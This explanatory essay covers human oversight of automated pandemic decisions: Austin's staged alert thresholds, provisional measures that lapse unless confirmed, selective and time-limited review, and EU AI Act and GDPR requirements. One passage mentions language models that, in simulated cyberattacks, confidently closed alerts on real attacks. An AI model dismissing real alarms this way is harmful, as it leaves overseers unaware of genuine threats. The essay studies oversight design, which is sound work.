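Before a wave of infections, officials can agree on the measures they will take at each level of disease. When the figures reach one of those levels, the officials will already have debated whether to act.

Austin, Texas, had a staged alert system of this kind from May 2020. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes four stages for the city and its surroundings, home to about 2.2 million people. They run from blue (people should avoid large gatherings) through yellow and orange (no indoor dining) to red (a stay-at-home order). The trigger is average daily COVID-19 hospital admissions over the past week. In the modelled version, the city moves to yellow above 10 admissions a day, to orange above 20 and to red above 120. It relaxes when the average falls below the same threshold, but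 stays in each stage for at least two weeks.

The designers chose admissions because case counts depend on how many people get tested, and deaths come weeks after infection. They used simulated epidemics to find the thresholds that kept COVID-19 patients within Austin's 331 intensive care beds in at least 95% of runs, with the least burden on society. A day in each stage counted as ten times the burden of a day in the stage below. The table compares these thresholds with other schemes in 300 new simulations.

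| Scheme | Trigger | Median days in the strictest stage | Chance of running out of intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, four stages | Hospital admissions | 14 | 2.7% |
| Austin, two stages | Hospital admissions | 65 | 1.7% |
| French thresholds | Share of intensive care beds with COVID-19 patients | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard thresholds | New cases per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

The French thresholds did worse than Austin's four-stage scheme on both counts, presumably because intensive care fills up after admissions rise, so the lockdowns started late and had to last longer. But the comparison favours Austin's scheme, because its designers fitted its thresholds to the same model they used for the test.

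In practice, Austin went to red on 23 December 2020, and its number of intensive care patients peaked just below the limit on 12 January. By 22 March 2021, the county that contains most of Austin had reported 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole. The people who reported these results also designed the scheme, and some worked for the city.

Other evidence makes it hard to credit the scheme with the whole difference. *Disproportionate impacts of COVID-19 in a large US city* estimates that Texans were 1.3 times as likely as residents of that county to catch the virus by June 2021, a much smaller gap than in deaths. It also estimates that by 23 September 2020, four months into the scheme, a larger share of people had been infected in the county (10.6%) than in the state (7.2%). State and city measures also overlapped. According to *Real-time pandemic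 surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data*, Austin ordered masks and limited gatherings on 15 June 2020, and Texas closed bars on 26 June and ordered masks on 3 July.

Nobody seems to have measured how much time the scheme saved. It could be a lot, since the Welsh Government took 18 days from advice to lockdown in October 2020. But if admissions double every week, the scheme's weekly average crosses a threshold about three days after the daily figure does. Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) chose a weekly average in an earlier study for Austin, *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, so that random swings would not trigger a lockdown.

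Austin's officials could still depart from the scheme. A city can authorise in advance only what it has the power to order, and the state could overrule Austin. Texas had already forced the city to relax its first stay-at-home order on 1 May 2020.

Thresholds can also go out of date. In October 2020 Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care beds for COVID-19 from 331 to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The designers recalculated and found that the orange and red stages had to start earlier. City leaders, worried about public trust, did not announce the change until admissions were rising. A program using the old thresholds would probably have locked down too late, since beds nearly ran out even with the new ones.

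In a simulation by Duque and colleagues, the time a city spends in lockdown depends heavily on how well people at high risk are protected. The simulation has only a lockdown and a relaxed state. If people at high risk avoid 95% of the transmission they would otherwise face, the city locks down at 80 admissions a day until the end of September 2020 and at 215 after that, and it spends about 135 days in lockdown. An arbitrary trigger of 50 would add more than 150 days. If people at high risk avoid only 80% of that transmission, the first trigger has to fall to 30, and the city spends 346 days in lockdown.

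Choosing a threshold also means choosing how many deaths to accept. The 135-day policy keeps hospitals within capacity but leads to about 2,900 deaths, compared with 81 if the lockdown never lifts. Officials who agree to "80 admissions a day" are also accepting the higher death toll, so the designers should show them both figures.

### Provisional measures that expire

An automated system can also start a mild measure as soon as its alarm goes off, and the measure expires unless a health officer confirms it. The officer can cancel it at any time.

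Suppose a system raises 25 alarms a year, 20 of them false, as in the earlier example of 1,000 signals. Each alarm sends 60 pupils home for ten days. The officer takes a day to check an alarm, and she stops 65% of the false ones and confirms all the real ones.

| Arrangement | School days lost to false alarms | Delay in a real outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts, with no review | 12,000 | None |
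| The officer approves first | 4,200 | One day |
| The measure starts at once and lapses after a day unless she confirms it | 4,980 | None |

With provisional action, each of the 13 false alarms that the reviewer stops still keeps 60 pupils out of school for a day, for a total of 780 missed school days. But none of the five real outbreaks gets an extra day to grow. If infections double every three days, an extra day would increase them by 26%.

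The expiry time should be somewhat longer than the review usually takes. If a measure expires after one day and the reviewing officer is ill, it lapses even during a real outbreak. A three-day limit prevents most such lapses, and the officer can still cancel the measure on the first day if the alarm is false. The longer limit is worse only when nobody reviews a false alarm, because the measure then stays in place for two extra days.

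The system could keep a measure in force by reissuing it every time it expires, so the rules should require new evidence for a renewal. The officer may also find it harder to cancel a measure already running than to refuse one that hasn't started. If the outbreak turns out to be real, people will remember that she sent the children back. The design also works only for measures that can end, which excludes giving people a vaccine.

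### Sending only some decisions to a person

With selective review, the system acts by itself on easy cases and passes uncertain or high-stakes ones to a person, who can stop only the cases she receives. If each check takes five minutes, reviewing 150 of 1,000 decisions takes 12.5 hours, compared with about 83 hours to review them all.

In March 2026, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, worked out which parts of a decision are most worth a person's time. An AI system first judges every part, such as the evidence and the originality of a scientific paper. A person then judges only a few, and a program combines all the judgements to predict the outcome. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking the person about one part is

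value = β² × Var(H⊥)

H⊥ is the part of the person's judgement that cannot be predicted from the AI's. Var(H⊥) is how much that part varies from case to case, and β is how strongly it bears on the outcome.

A large difference between the AI's estimate and a person's is therefore not enough reason to ask the person. If a system always overestimates school absences by a fifth, a program can subtract the excess. But if it gives every district the same score for how well parents will comply, and officials know that districts differ widely, the department should ask the officials.

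Tan and colleagues tested this on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with ten aspects per paper. Human judgements on three aspects predicted the reviewers' average score almost as well as judgements on all ten. A language model extracted the human judgements from existing reviews, so no reviewer took part in the test. Tan and colleagues say this probably makes the results look better than they would be in use. The rule ended up choosing the same three aspects for every paper. A health department would need many past decisions with both AI and human judgements to find its own three aspects, and it would have none for a new disease.

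A simpler and more common rule is to send a case to a person when the system reports low confidence. This rule misses mistakes that the system makes with high confidence. Suppose the system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and sends a reviewer the 150 decisions with the lowest confidence, which include 60 of the mistakes. If the reviewer catches 65% of those, she corrects 39 and 61 remain. Now suppose a new virus causes symptoms that look just like influenza. The system has processed thousands of influenza cases and reports high confidence, so only 10 of its 100 mistakes reach the reviewer. Even if she catches all 10, 90 remain.

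The language models in the simulated computer attacks failed in this way when they closed alerts on real attacks. Choosing cases for review by their stakes instead of the system's confidence helps, provided that "do nothing" counts as a high-stakes decision. A department could also check a random 5% of the confident decisions. That would turn up four or five of the 90 mistakes, enough to suggest a problem. Random checks work much less well for a rare missed emergency, because a 5% sample has only a 5% chance of including it.

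### Making the review faster

A health department can also keep full review but make it faster. If a duty officer spends an hour reviewing the message on Friday evening, infections grow by 1% before it goes out, compared with about 80% if the review waits until Monday.

A duty officer who can be reached by phone also needs the authority to act. Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues note in *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* that some emergency powers in the United States belong only to elected officials such as governors. If the governor has not delegated any of these powers, the duty officer can only try to reach the governor. Campbell and colleagues recommend agreeing on decision processes before a crisis, but say that officials rarely have the time and money to do so.

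Prepared evidence summaries save reviewers reading time, as they did for the law students who checked debt cases using quotations from the file. The summaries should also list missing information, such as data from a hospital that has not reported. If the same system writes both the recommendation and the summary, it may leave the same fact out of both.

A time limit on review caps the delay, but it may lower the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Phoning a hospital might take 40 minutes, so a 30-minute limit would rule out the one check that doesn't depend on the system's own data. In the experiment with alien medicine, people under time pressure relied too much on the AI when they saw its recommendation first, so a reviewer with little time might do better to write down her own view before reading the recommendation.

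The formula for the break-even delay gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy a department can give up for faster review. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time, its wrong decisions do five times as much harm as its right ones, and a reviewer catches 65% of errors in six hours. If infections double every three days, a one-hour limit reduces harm as long as she still catches about 51% of errors. If they double every 14 days, she has to catch about 62%. A strict limit is therefore easier to justify in a fast epidemic.

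The department also has to decide what happens if the reviewer hasn't finished by the deadline. If the measure then takes effect, a busy reviewer approves it by doing nothing, and the hardest cases are the most likely to go through unchecked. If the measure lapses, the department fails to act in those same cases. Starting a mild provisional measure while the reviewer finishes avoids both putting the full measure into effect unreviewed and doing nothing.

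### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed rules on human oversight, but only for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, developers must design such systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
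- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

The article does not generally require a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. Oversight has to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so for some uses a person who watches and can intervene may be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for police and border control.

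The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of high-risk uses, but none involves a pandemic. *Essential Services Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the Commission's guidelines as a draft. The classifications below are therefore interpretations of the law by analogy, not rulings.

| Pandemic use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking patients in an emergency department | Yes | The Commission lists emergency triage |
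| Deciding who is eligible for a vaccine | Probably | The list covers eligibility for public healthcare |
| Choosing which travellers to test | Probably | The Act lists assessing the health risk posed by people entering the EU |
| Reading chest X-rays | Usually | The software is a medical device |
| Searching social media for signs of an outbreak | Probably not | It resembles general disaster forecasting |
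| Closing schools or locking down a city | Probably not | No listed use seems to fit |

The Act is strictest about decisions on individuals and may not cover the measures that affect the most people, although other laws still determine who can order a lockdown. A system can still be high-risk if a human approves its decisions. For example, the Commission treats a system as high-risk even if it only recommends whether to grant someone unemployment benefit. But it exempts some preparatory tools, such as one that interprets wildfire data for analysts and a commander, who then evaluate and confirm its assessment.

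None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A health ministry that introduces a vaccine-allocation system in mid-2027 and makes no significant design changes could therefore run it for about three years before Article 14 applies.

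Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic quarantine order based on someone's phone location would almost certainly fall under this rule, even if it lapsed after a day. The main exception for governments is that EU or national law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. If the decision uses health data, the government also needs either the person's explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest. A health ministry would therefore need legislation authorising automatic quarantine before introducing it.

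### Responsibility without control

A required signature can make an official responsible for decisions she does not really control. If she has five minutes per outbreak plan, she may sign a hundred plans in a day. If one of them is badly wrong, the people who bought the system and set her workload can blame her because she signed it.

The AI Act only partly addresses this. It requires developers to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, but awareness does not give the official more time to review. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also argues that the focus on developers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Organisations that use high-risk systems will have to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). The same paper cites an EU study in which only 26%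 of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

Removing the signature would not give anyone more control, however, and it could leave people with nobody to complain to. It would be better to hold people responsible for what they actually decide. The officials who set a threshold should answer for it, whoever sets the reviewer's workload should answer for that, and the reviewer should answer for errors she had the time and evidence to catch.

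A department can also test whether its reviewers have any control by planting 20 recommendations it knows are wrong among the real ones. It would block any that a reviewer approved from taking effect. The good reviewer described earlier would catch about 13, and the poor one about 4. If a reviewer catches only 4, the department should cut her caseload or give her better evidence before relying on her approval.
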